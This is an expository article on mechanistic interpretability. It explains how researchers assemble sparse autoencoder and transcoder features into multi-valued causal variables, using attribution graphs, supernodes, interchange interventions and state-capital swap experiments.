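# Assembling sparse dictionary features into multi-valued causal variables

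## From features to a variable with values

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Many researchers in the field use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into thousands or millions of features, each inactive most of the time and active to varying degrees the rest of the time. But explaining how a network reaches an answer usually requires a variable that takes one of several values and affects later steps. For example, the variable might be "the state in question", with values such as Texas and California. Building such a variable from autoencoder features requires several further decisions, and researchers disagree about how to make them and how to check the result.

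When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, correctly answers "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found several features in the model that are active on text about Texas. When they suppressed those features and activated features they had found for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This looks very much like replacing Texas with California in a slot for the state. But the features were separate units, and the researchers had sorted them into Texas and California groups by hand.

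### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Its state at a given layer and token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of a small network where this vector has 512 entries, one for each neuron. Interpreting the neurons one by one fails because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in that layer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's working explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. This can work as long as only a few concepts are present at a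 time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector $x$ and produces a long list $f$ of feature activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU is a function that replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the list as well as it can:

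$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt vector is therefore an offset plus a weighted sum of directions, with the feature activations as the weights. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small over a set $X$ of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left( \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1\right)$$

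The term with the squared norm is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. It penalizes every unit of activation, so most features are exactly zero on any given token. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues also hold every direction to length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations to match.

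The researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder has, and this number is called the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. Some researchers instead use a transcoder, which works the same way except that it learns to produce a layer's output from its input. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, uses transcoders with 16,384 features for each layer of two small Gemma 3 models. Lindsey and colleagues trained a variant with 30 million features across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

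The loss has no term for what features mean or which ones belong together, so two features that both respond to Texas may be thousands of entries apart in the dictionary with nothing to link them. The reconstruction is also never perfect, so anyone who edits features has to decide what to do with the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to capture. Bricken and colleagues leave that part unchanged. To switch off a feature, they subtract its activation times its direction from the original vector. A feature can be set to any other activation by adding the difference between the new activation and the old one, times the direction.

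### Causal models and interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that determines its value from the values of the other variables. A causal model for the Dallas prompt could have three variables, City, State and Capital. City is Dallas, State is computed from City as Texas, and Capital is computed from State as Austin. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant. If we fix State at California and leave City at Dallas, Capital becomes Sacramento.

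Ordinary prompts cannot show whether the variable State is needed, because a lookup table from cities directly to capitals would give the same answers. Only interventions can distinguish the table from the chain. Real networks may contain both. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons in two steps on the Dallas prompt but also uses a shortcut that skips Texas.

A neural network is itself a causal model whose variables are millions of activations, so a researcher can intervene in matching ways on the network and on the small causal model and compare the outputs. The standard method is the interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs either model on one input, the base, while fixing part of it to the state it has on another input, the source. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with addition,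 using 17+25 as the base and 30+47 as the source. The small causal model has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for the base (7 and 5 make 12) and 0 for the source. Fixing the carry at 0 while adding 17 and 25 changes the answer from 42 to 32. In the network, the researcher fixes the features thought to represent the carry to their activations on 30+47. If the network also gives 32, that is one piece of evidence that those features represent the carry.

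In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) do the same with months in Llama-3.1-8B. Their base is "two months after April", and their source is "six months after October". Swapping in only the source's starting month should turn the question into "two months after October", so the model should answer December.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the two outputs agree:

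$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\,H_{V\leftarrow c}(b)=N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\,\right]$$

$D$ is a set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $c$. The left side of the equality is the output of the causal model $H$ on the base, with the variable $V$ fixed at its source value. The right side is the output of the network $N$ on the base, with the chosen features $\Pi$ fixed at their source activations. Each pair for which the two outputs match counts as one.

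The score depends heavily on which pairs go into $D$. In the addition task, a randomly chosen source leaves the right answer unchanged half the time, and on those pairs an intervention that does nothing gets a perfect score. Mueller and colleagues therefore draw half of their test set from pairs that require a different answer. They also discard examples that the network gets wrong without any intervention, so their scores cover only examples it already gets right.

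A score also depends on where in the network the swap is made. Feucht and colleagues can swap the starting month with more than 95% accuracy just before the block of neurons in layer 18. Immediately after that block, accuracy falls by about 80 percentage points because the model has started to combine the month with the number of months to add. A claim that a network has a variable should therefore include the layer and token position.

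### Assembling a variable: five features for three states

To build a variable out of dictionary features, a researcher needs three things that an autoencoder does not supply. The feature group is the set of features assigned to the variable. The value map is the rule that turns the group's activations into one of the variable's values. The setting rule fixes the activations to write into the network for each value.

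In an invented example, a dictionary has five features for three states. T1 is active on text about Texas in general and T2 on the names of Texan cities. C is active on anything to do with California. N1 is active on New York State and N2 on New York City. On the Dallas prompt, T1 is 4, T2 is 6 and the others are 0. The value map adds up the activations for each state and picks the state with the largest sum, or "none" if all five activations are zero. The sums are 10 for Texas and 0 for the other two states, so the value is Texas.

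To set the variable to California, the setting rule copies activations from a prompt about Oakland, on which C is 9 and the rest are 0. T1 goes from 4 to 0, T2 from 6 to 0, and C from 0 to 9. This subtracts 4 times the direction of T1 and 6 times the direction of T2 from the activation vector, and adds 9 times the direction of C. The value map now gives California. If the group carries the state, the network should answer "Sacramento".

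Other value maps are also reasonable. One picks the state with the single most active feature. It agrees with the sum on both prompts, but if the group's activations were T1 = 4, T2 = 6 and C = 9, the sum would pick Texas by 10 to 9, while this map would pick California because C is the largest.

Even with the map settled, many different patterns of activation share a value:

| Pattern | T1 | T2 | C | N1 | N2 | Value |
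|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas prompt | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Texas |
| Text that names the state and no city | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Texas |
| A faint trace of a Texan city | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Texas |
| Dallas and Oakland together | 4 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Texas |
| Oakland prompt | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | California |
| No state mentioned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Every activation pattern in which T1 + T2 exceeds both C and N1 + N2 counts as Texas. There are infinitely many such patterns, so "set the variable to Texas" does not specify a single one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) makes the general point that whenever a value map is many-to-one, the causal model cannot distinguish between activation patterns that share a value, so an intervention needs an extra rule to pick one. The paper's experiment, on synthetic data, uses the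 pattern nearest to the current one.

In the five-feature example, the Oakland prompt has C at 9 and everything else at 0. The closest pattern that counts as Texas lies just past the border between the two states, with T1 and T2 at about 3 each and C at about 6, so the California feature keeps two thirds of its activation. Copying the Dallas activations instead gives a Texas total of 10 and no California activation. The value map counts both as correct ways to set the variable to Texas, but there is no reason to expect the network to give the same answer after each.

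The methods in common use differ just as much. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a 2026 paper, lists steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction; ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero or a reference average; and patching, which copies the activation from another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues inhibit a group by clamping it to a negative multiple of its original activation. A report that "setting the state to California worked" is hard to assess unless it also gives the group, the map and the setting rule.

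The 2026 paper also points to a gap in how researchers choose the group. They usually rank features by how closely the activations track some behaviour across ordinary prompts, then intervene on the top-ranked ones. But a feature can track the state perfectly and still have little effect on the answer when researchers intervene on that feature.

### Constructive causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues give the general form of this construction. The low-level model $L$ is the network described through its units, and $H$ is the small causal model. An alignment between them consists of a partition and a family of value maps. The partition divides the low-level units into non-overlapping cells, one for each variable of $H$, plus a leftover cell for units that correspond to nothing in $H$. Each variable's value map turns the joint state of its cell into a value of the variable. In the example,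 the cell for State is {T1, T2, C, N1, N2}. Features for cities and for the names of capitals go into the cells of City and Capital, and the thousands of features about other things go into the leftover cell.

$H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ under this alignment if the following equation holds for every intervention $i$ that sets one or more complete cells and to which the value maps apply:

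$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

"Solve" stands for the values that all the variables take under the intervention. The function $\tau$ applies the value maps to the state of the network, and $\omega$ applies them to the intervention. A researcher can intervene in the network and then translate the result into the small model, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in that model. Both must give the same result.

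This condition makes the value map testable. Suppose a researcher sets the group to T1 = 4, T2 = 6 and C = 9 on a prompt asking for the capital of a state. Under the sum, the variable's value is Texas, so if the abstraction holds, the network should answer "Austin". If the network answers "Sacramento", the sum is the wrong map for this group, even if it labels every ordinary prompt correctly.

The equation can hold exactly. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand for a puzzle with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The causal model has one true-or-false variable for each pair, and each variable is assigned four neurons. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 pairs of base and source. They check by computer that the equation holds for every intervention in its scope. When a network learns the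 same task by training, inspecting its weights doesn't reveal whether it contains the two variables. Geiger and colleagues find an alignment only after they learn a new coordinate system for its neurons, using a method called distributed alignment search (DAS).

No large language model comes close to an exact match, so researchers use interchange intervention accuracy, which Geiger and colleagues treat as a graded version of the same condition. Sparse autoencoders add another approximation. The theory assumes that activation vectors can be converted to features and back without loss, but the reconstruction error is never zero, so a dictionary translates the network only approximately.

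If two inputs put the cell in the same state but require different values of the variable, no value map can be right for both, and the abstraction does not hold. For example, suppose N1 and N2 are both zero on a prompt about Buffalo. All five features are then zero, just as they are on a prompt that mentions no state, so no value map can assign "New York" to the first prompt and "none" to the second.

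One must also decide how finely to divide the values. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Values can be so fine that they separate cases with the same effect, or so coarse that they merge cases with different effects. Feucht and colleagues found that the twelve values one would expect for a question about months can be too coarse for Llama-3.1-8B. When they copied the model's intermediate result into plain addition prompts, the model produced different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, although both stand for September. At that point in the network the variable is an ordinary sum, and a map with twelve values would merge patterns that the model keeps apart.

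### Exclusive features and a single slot

States look like an ideal case for a variable, because a city lies in only one of them. The state features, however, are not mutually exclusive. T1 and T2 are active together on the Dallas prompt, and C may well join them in a sentence that compares Dallas with Oakland. The sparsity term in the loss penalizes total activation, regardless of which features are active together. A variable holds one value at a time by definition, so setting it to California removes Texas. With features, Texas has to be removed separately. If C is raised to 9 while T1 and T2 stay unchanged, later layers receive a mixture that text about a single city may never produce.

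The sentence with both cities contains two states, and one variable cannot hold both. A causal model would need two variables, perhaps "state of the first city" and "state of the second", but a list of active features does not show which state goes with which city. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises this as a general doubt about treating a network's internal state as a "bag of features", since most computer programs rely on data structures much more complex than sets or bags.

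Strict exclusivity in the data also doesn't guarantee one unit per value. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with four alternatives, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time, each followed by its own next token. A single neuron that can only be on or off has to help predict that token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron is on for A alone, and ln 2, about 0.7, if it is on for either A or B. Training on prediction therefore favours a neuron that stands for "A or B", which is not a value of the variable. Bricken and colleagues argue that the squared error in an autoencoder's loss avoids this problem. Whether a real dictionary's features match the values of a variable still has to be established case by case.

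Researchers take four approaches to assembling the variable. Some group features by the part they play in a computation. Others name the variable first and then look for what represents it in the model. A third group treats the variable as a shape in activation space that many features cover together, and a fourth changes how the dictionary is trained so that its features come already grouped. Across these approaches, researchers disagree about whether the same variable can be found with a different dictionary, whether the features assigned to a value cover every case of it, and what intervention results are needed before a group of features counts as a variable.

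## First view: group features by the part they play in a computation

One approach to the assembly problem is to leave the dictionary as it is and use its features as a vocabulary. To explain a particular answer from the model, a researcher groups the features that do the same job in producing it and treats them as one unit. The dictionary then doesn't need a feature for "the state in question", or even one feature that represents Texas on its own.

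*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) provides a good argument for grouping features afterwards. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features from larger dictionaries seemed to cover fewer. Describing the step at which the model prepares to write "during" therefore requires combining several features.

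Even with a better dictionary, researchers would still need to group features, because the right grouping depends on the question. In another example from Ameisen and colleagues, an 18-layer research model completes an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different letter cases and contexts. They count as one feature in this analysis because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt and all three raise the activations of the same later features. A researcher studying capital letters would want them separate, and grouping after training allows either choice.

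This view also allows for features with more than one meaning. In a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy", because its response to Jordan is what matters on that prompt.

### Attribution graphs

To say that two features do the same job, a researcher needs a record of what each one does. An attribution graph gives this record for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues start from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activation vector at one layer and helps reconstruct the output of every block of neurons from that layer on. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model". On its own, this model is a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test text.

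They therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. They add the reconstruction errors back in as constants. They also keep the original run's values for the attention patterns, which control how much information each token position draws from the others, and for the factors that rescale the activation vector. The corrected copy gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear.

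The graph has nodes for the active features at each token position, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation function:

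$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

This allows a researcher to merge nodes. In the invented example with five features, T1 is 4 and T2 is 6 on the Dallas prompt. Suppose a later feature that makes "Austin" more likely has a weight of 0.5 from T1 and 0.25 from T2. The two edges are 2 and 1.5, so a single "Texas" node with an edge of 3.5 gives the later feature the same input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along routes of every length is

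$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold but often leaves hundreds.

The graph shows a feature's role in the corrected copy, which leaves out parts of the original model's computation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows that information moved from one token to another but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right option. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

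### Supernodes made by hand

A supernode is a set of nodes in an attribution graph that a researcher treats as one. Researchers summarized circuits this way before cross-layer transcoders were introduced. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, choose the verb that follows phrases such as "The girl that the teacher sees", where the verb must agree with "girl". They paired each phrase with the same phrase with a plural subject, such as "girls". For each autoencoder feature, they estimated how much the model's preference between "has" and "have" would change if the feature took its activation from the other phrase.

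The resulting circuits had 86 and 223 nodes, which were sorted by hand into groups such as "noun number detectors" and "verb form discriminators". The subject's grammatical number is a variable with two values, so a group of noun number detectors covers the whole variable. The circuits were small enough to annotate, but they accounted for only about a fifth of each model's performance on the task.

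Ameisen and colleagues give no fixed rule for forming supernodes. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar next tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the features in a group to raise each other's activations and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. To draw an arrow between two groups, they add up the edges from the features in the first and take a weighted average over the features in the second. They also tried clustering features by their directions and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

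Lindsey and colleagues call the process of grouping features somewhat subjective and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. A critic could therefore say that they chose whichever groups made a good diagram. The best reply is to settle on the groups before intervening on them, and they report doing this.

On the Dallas prompt, their groups include "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "say" groups contain features that raise the probability of a particular next word, while the "Texas" features are active on text about Texas. When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" group, the activations of "Texas" and "say Austin" fell, while "say a capital" hardly changed. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. With "Dallas" inhibited, the model output the capitals of other states, and with "say a capital" inhibited,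 it output words that were not capitals.

Some of this agreement is automatic. The researchers apply each intervention up to a chosen layer and hold the blocks of neurons up to that point at precomputed outputs, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. The changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence because the method does not guarantee them. The researchers also choose the strength of each intervention. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change an answer, so they used negative multiples of the original activation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their interventions capture the mechanism incompletely. Group size also matters. In the acronym example, the group for saying an A in the middle has one feature and the group for saying a D at the start has six. Inhibiting the one-feature group did little at the standard strength,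 and the effect appeared only at five times that strength.

### Swapping one state for another

Inhibiting a group removes a value without specifying what should replace it. Ameisen and colleagues saw this on the sum 36 + 59, where Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for the last digit of each number. When they inhibited the feature for the 6, the model confidently answered 98. Its last digit matches 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. But when they inhibited the feature for the 9, the model answered 91, whereas using the 6 twice would have given 92.

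A swap does specify the new value. To change "Austin" to "Sacramento", Lindsey and colleagues swapped in California features from the graph of a matching prompt about Oakland, whose groups formed the corresponding sequence "Oakland", "California", "say Sacramento". The features that turn a state into its capital evidently work with either state as input, which a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not explain.

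They repeated the swap with places that are not US states. It worked, but required larger activations. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit that handles the original prompt. If so, the model's variable has something like a natural range of values, with the US states inside it and other places near its edge. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a few swaps on one prompt, and the researchers selected successful ones. Testing all fifty states would require a graph and a set of groups for each, and sorting a single graph by hand can take an experienced researcher one to two hours.

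### Probe prompting

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use fixed rules instead of a person to sort features. They work with Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. The method starts from the attribution graph of a seed prompt, such as the one about Dallas, and keeps the features that account for 95% of the influence on the output.

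A language model then lists the main concepts in the seed prompt and writes four or five probe prompts, which resemble the seed but mention different things. Examples are "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The researchers run every feature on every probe and record where its activation peaks and how spread out it is. Threshold rules convert this record into one of four roles:

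| Role | Pattern across the probes | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes | Texas |
| Concept | Peaks on content words, but on several related ones | Texas |
| Say-X | Peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before a particular content word, from layer 7 on | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Active across the whole probe without a clear peak | (capital) related |

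One feature in layer 20 shows why a single prompt isn't enough. On the seed prompt it peaks on "is", so it could be a feature for that word. Across the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)". Finally, the method merges features that share both a role and a name, and drops those whose role or name changes too much from probe to probe.

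On the Dallas prompt, this method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A human-made version of the same graph, published on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, has 21 features in five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo found that 53% of the influence between the prompt and the output passes through the automatic groups, compared with 30% for the human ones. The automatic groups should cover more because they contain more than twenty times as many features, so the comparison is weak evidence of their quality.

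The swaps are a better test. Birardi and Paulo made a graph for each of the fifty states, using one city per state, and tried to turn every state's answer into every other state's, for 2,450 ordered pairs in total. They added −2 times the contribution of the original state's features and, by default, 20 times the contribution of the new state's features to the model's activation vector. They left attention free to change, so less of the effect was guaranteed in advance than in the experiments with fixed attention. A swap counted as a success if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new state's capital.

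The labelled swap succeeded on 72.8% of pairs. A control that used the same number of random features in each layer, drawn from outside all the task-related groups, succeeded on 0.7%. Another control ignored the groups and picked the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the labelled swap. It succeeded on 4.2%. Neither the number of edited features nor their total influence can explain the result.

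The 72.8% figure is still higher than someone would get if they had to choose the settings in advance. The method has groups for the city, the state and the capital, and the researchers tried all seven combinations of the three on each pair. If the default strength failed, they searched for one that worked, and they counted the pair as a success if any attempt succeeded. The random control got the same search, so the search does not explain the gap between 72.8% and 0.7%. The pooled rate also measures control over the whole chain, not over State alone. In the causal model, which runs from City to State to Capital, changing any of the three should change the answer, so a swap that writes in the features for "Sacramento" can succeed without involving California. Only the swaps that edit the state groups alone test State directly.

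Birardi and Paulo compared automatic and human-made groups only on swaps towards Texas, because Dallas was the only prompt with human-made groups. Swaps using the automatic Texas groups succeeded from 40 of the other 49 states, those using the human-made groups from 38, and those using random features from none. The automatic and human conditions both used automatic groups for the state being removed, so the test compares only two versions of the Texas features. The results suggest that rules can replace the human sorter on this prompt, and that most of the 458 features are unnecessary for the swap, since 21 did about as well.

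Outside geography the results vary widely:

| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Without human-made groups for the other three tasks, it is unclear whether the failures come from the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder. Some of the failures with states may come from the model itself. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly ever worked as targets, and Gemma-2-2B often doesn't give their capitals as its first choice even without an intervention.

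In three of the four tasks, the random control features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they didn't lead the model to any particular new answer. If an experiment only checks whether "Austin" disappears, a random set of features could therefore score better than the correct one.

### Clustering by inputs and outputs

Probe prompting infers a feature's job from where it is active. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, measure the job more directly, by what drives a unit and what it does to the output. Their units are the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, although the method would also work with dictionary features. For each neuron in the graph of a prompt they compute two lists. The input attribution gives the contribution of each token of the prompt to the neuron's activation $m$, and the output contribution gives the neuron's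 effect on the score $\ell_j$ of each likely next token:

$$\text{in}_i = x^{(i)}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x^{(i)}} \qquad\qquad \text{out}_j = m\cdot\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the vector for the $i$-th token. Two neurons have similar jobs if both lists are similar. For each prompt $c$, the method computes the cosine similarity of the input lists and of the output lists, and replaces negative values with zero. Call the results $p$ and $q$. The overall similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the set $C_{ij}$ of prompts in which both neurons appear:

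$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,p^{(c)}_{ij}\,q^{(c)}_{ij}}{p^{(c)}_{ij}+q^{(c)}_{ij}}$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either similarity is low. If two neurons have a similarity of 0.9 in the tokens they respond to but only 0.1 in their effects, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. This matters because Arora and colleagues often saw neurons with the same inputs and opposite effects. For example, two neurons might both respond to "Dallas", but one makes "Austin" more likely and the other makes it less likely. If they were in the same group, their effects would partly cancel out whenever a researcher turned the group up or down.

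The last step is spectral clustering. It treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and gives each neuron a few coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network. Strongly linked neurons end up close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the neurons into a number of clusters that the researcher chooses in advance.

Arora and colleagues grouped neurons into 64 clusters using a set of prompts about state capitals. With the harmonic mean, almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. When they ran k-means directly on the two joined lists, 10.3% of pairs did, and a few very large clusters dominated.

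A language model then wrote a label for each cluster. The researchers tested the clusters by setting the neurons in one at a time to zero on the Dallas prompt, where the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. For most clusters, this made little difference. Zeroing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Oklahoma borders Texas, and its name is also the first word of its capital, Oklahoma City, so the model may still have been naming a capital, but of a different state. When the researchers zeroed a cluster labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with 93.4% probability, as though it had identified the state but not gone on to find its capital.

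These results fit the two-step chain that researchers had earlier found by hand, but the method did not recover the chain's variables separately. The label "Dallas Texas" combines a city and a state, which the causal model assigns to different variables. The researchers only removed clusters and did not replace Texas with another state, so it is unclear whether these neurons would represent California as well as they represent Texas.

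### Sorting descriptions with a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, have a language model do the sorting, which is the simplest option. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature in the graph from five passages on which it is active and from the next tokens it makes more or less likely. The model then sorts the descriptions in three passes, first proposing groups for the 50 most influential features, then assigning the rest in batches of 50, and finally merging equivalent groups and dropping irrelevant ones. Processing a graph with about 80 nodes costs a few cents.

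The instructions tell the model to keep features for a concept apart from features that lead to saying its name. The model isn't given a feature's layer, token position or edges in the graph, so it otherwise groups features by what they seem to mean. The method only assumes that features in the same group play the same part in the computation.

This is enough for prompts about capitals. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries, and used Gemma-2-2B with transcoders trained separately for each layer. For 97 prompts, the method produced a group for the state or country in the middle of the chain. It missed the relevant features for two others, and for the last prompt the pruned graph contained no such features. Setting the group's activations to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely,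 including on prompts the model had got wrong.

Patel and colleagues' method works poorly on addition. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One set of features responds to a 6 and a 9 as last digits and leads to a sum ending in 5, while others estimate the rough size of the sum. A good grouping of an addition graph should therefore contain something like "last digit of the sum" or "approximate size". Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups it produced had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named for surface tokens such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% were groups for saying a number. Their model, Gemma-2-2B, may not add in exactly the same way as Haiku, but labels such as "plus sign" would not explain how any model adds.

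The groups on arithmetic nevertheless did well on a standard test of interpretability. Given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, a language model picked out the feature that belonged to the group 87% of the time, against 10% by chance. On 15 graphs with human-made groups, the automatic groups scored 93.4% on the same test and the human ones 66.6%. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a group can be coherent without showing how the model gets its answer. A person who groups features by their part in a computation may well produce groups that are harder to describe.

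### Neurons in place of dictionary features

Researchers who work directly with neurons need grouping as much as those whose dictionaries divide concepts too finely, since a single neuron rarely stands for a concept on its own. Arora and colleagues found their 64 clusters by grouping neurons, without a dictionary.

A dictionary offers units that are fewer or easier to name, and the size of that advantage depends on the method. In the work on verb agreement, Marks and colleagues accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance with 100 nodes and most of Gemma-2-2B's with 500. They needed about 1,500 and 50,000 neurons, respectively, to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours features because the feature circuits also included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, each of which counts as one node but can carry a lot of information. Arora and colleagues cite their own more recent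 work, in which circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

Patel and colleagues also ran their sorting method on neurons, using the same 100 prompts about capitals. It grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. The neuron groups were also less complete. On a prompt about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph had none. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the neuron graphs had about 148 units and the transcoder graphs about 45, so the neuron graphs included more units with weak influence. The method grouped 32 neurons and 27 features per graph.

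The low share may also reflect the grouping method, which needs a short description of each unit. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to describe. Arora and colleagues compare neurons by their inputs and effects on the prompts in question, so they don't need a general description of each neuron.

### From fifty values to one variable

Most of these groups stand for one value. "Texas" and "California" are separate supernodes, and the graph of the Dallas prompt can't connect them. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, and the features specific to California are inactive on that prompt. To get the variable State, a researcher has to combine groups from different prompts.

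None of the automatic methods does this. Probe prompting merges features with the same name, which keeps Texas and California apart by design. Patel and colleagues tell their sorter to judge groups relative to the prompt, so Texas might be one group and the surrounding Southern states another. ADAG assigns a similarity of zero to two neurons that never appear in the graph of the same prompt. Only one state can be the answer to a given question, so the neurons for two states may never appear together. ADAG can then put them in one cluster only through other neurons that resemble both.

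Swap experiments group the values into one variable. When Lindsey and colleagues replace the Texas group with the California group, they treat the two as alternative values of the same variable. Birardi and Paulo do this for all fifty states. Their feature group for State is the union of fifty smaller groups, each from the graph of a separate prompt. Their setting rule is to push down the old state's features and add the new state's. They have no explicit value map, the third thing a variable needs, because they never have to read the state off an arbitrary pattern of activations.

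Birardi and Paulo supply the slots themselves by specifying in advance that each prompt has an input, an intermediate step and an answer. This is how they know that Texas on one prompt corresponds to California on another. They don't claim to have identified the model's latent variables, and there is a separate dispute about what a successful swap proves.

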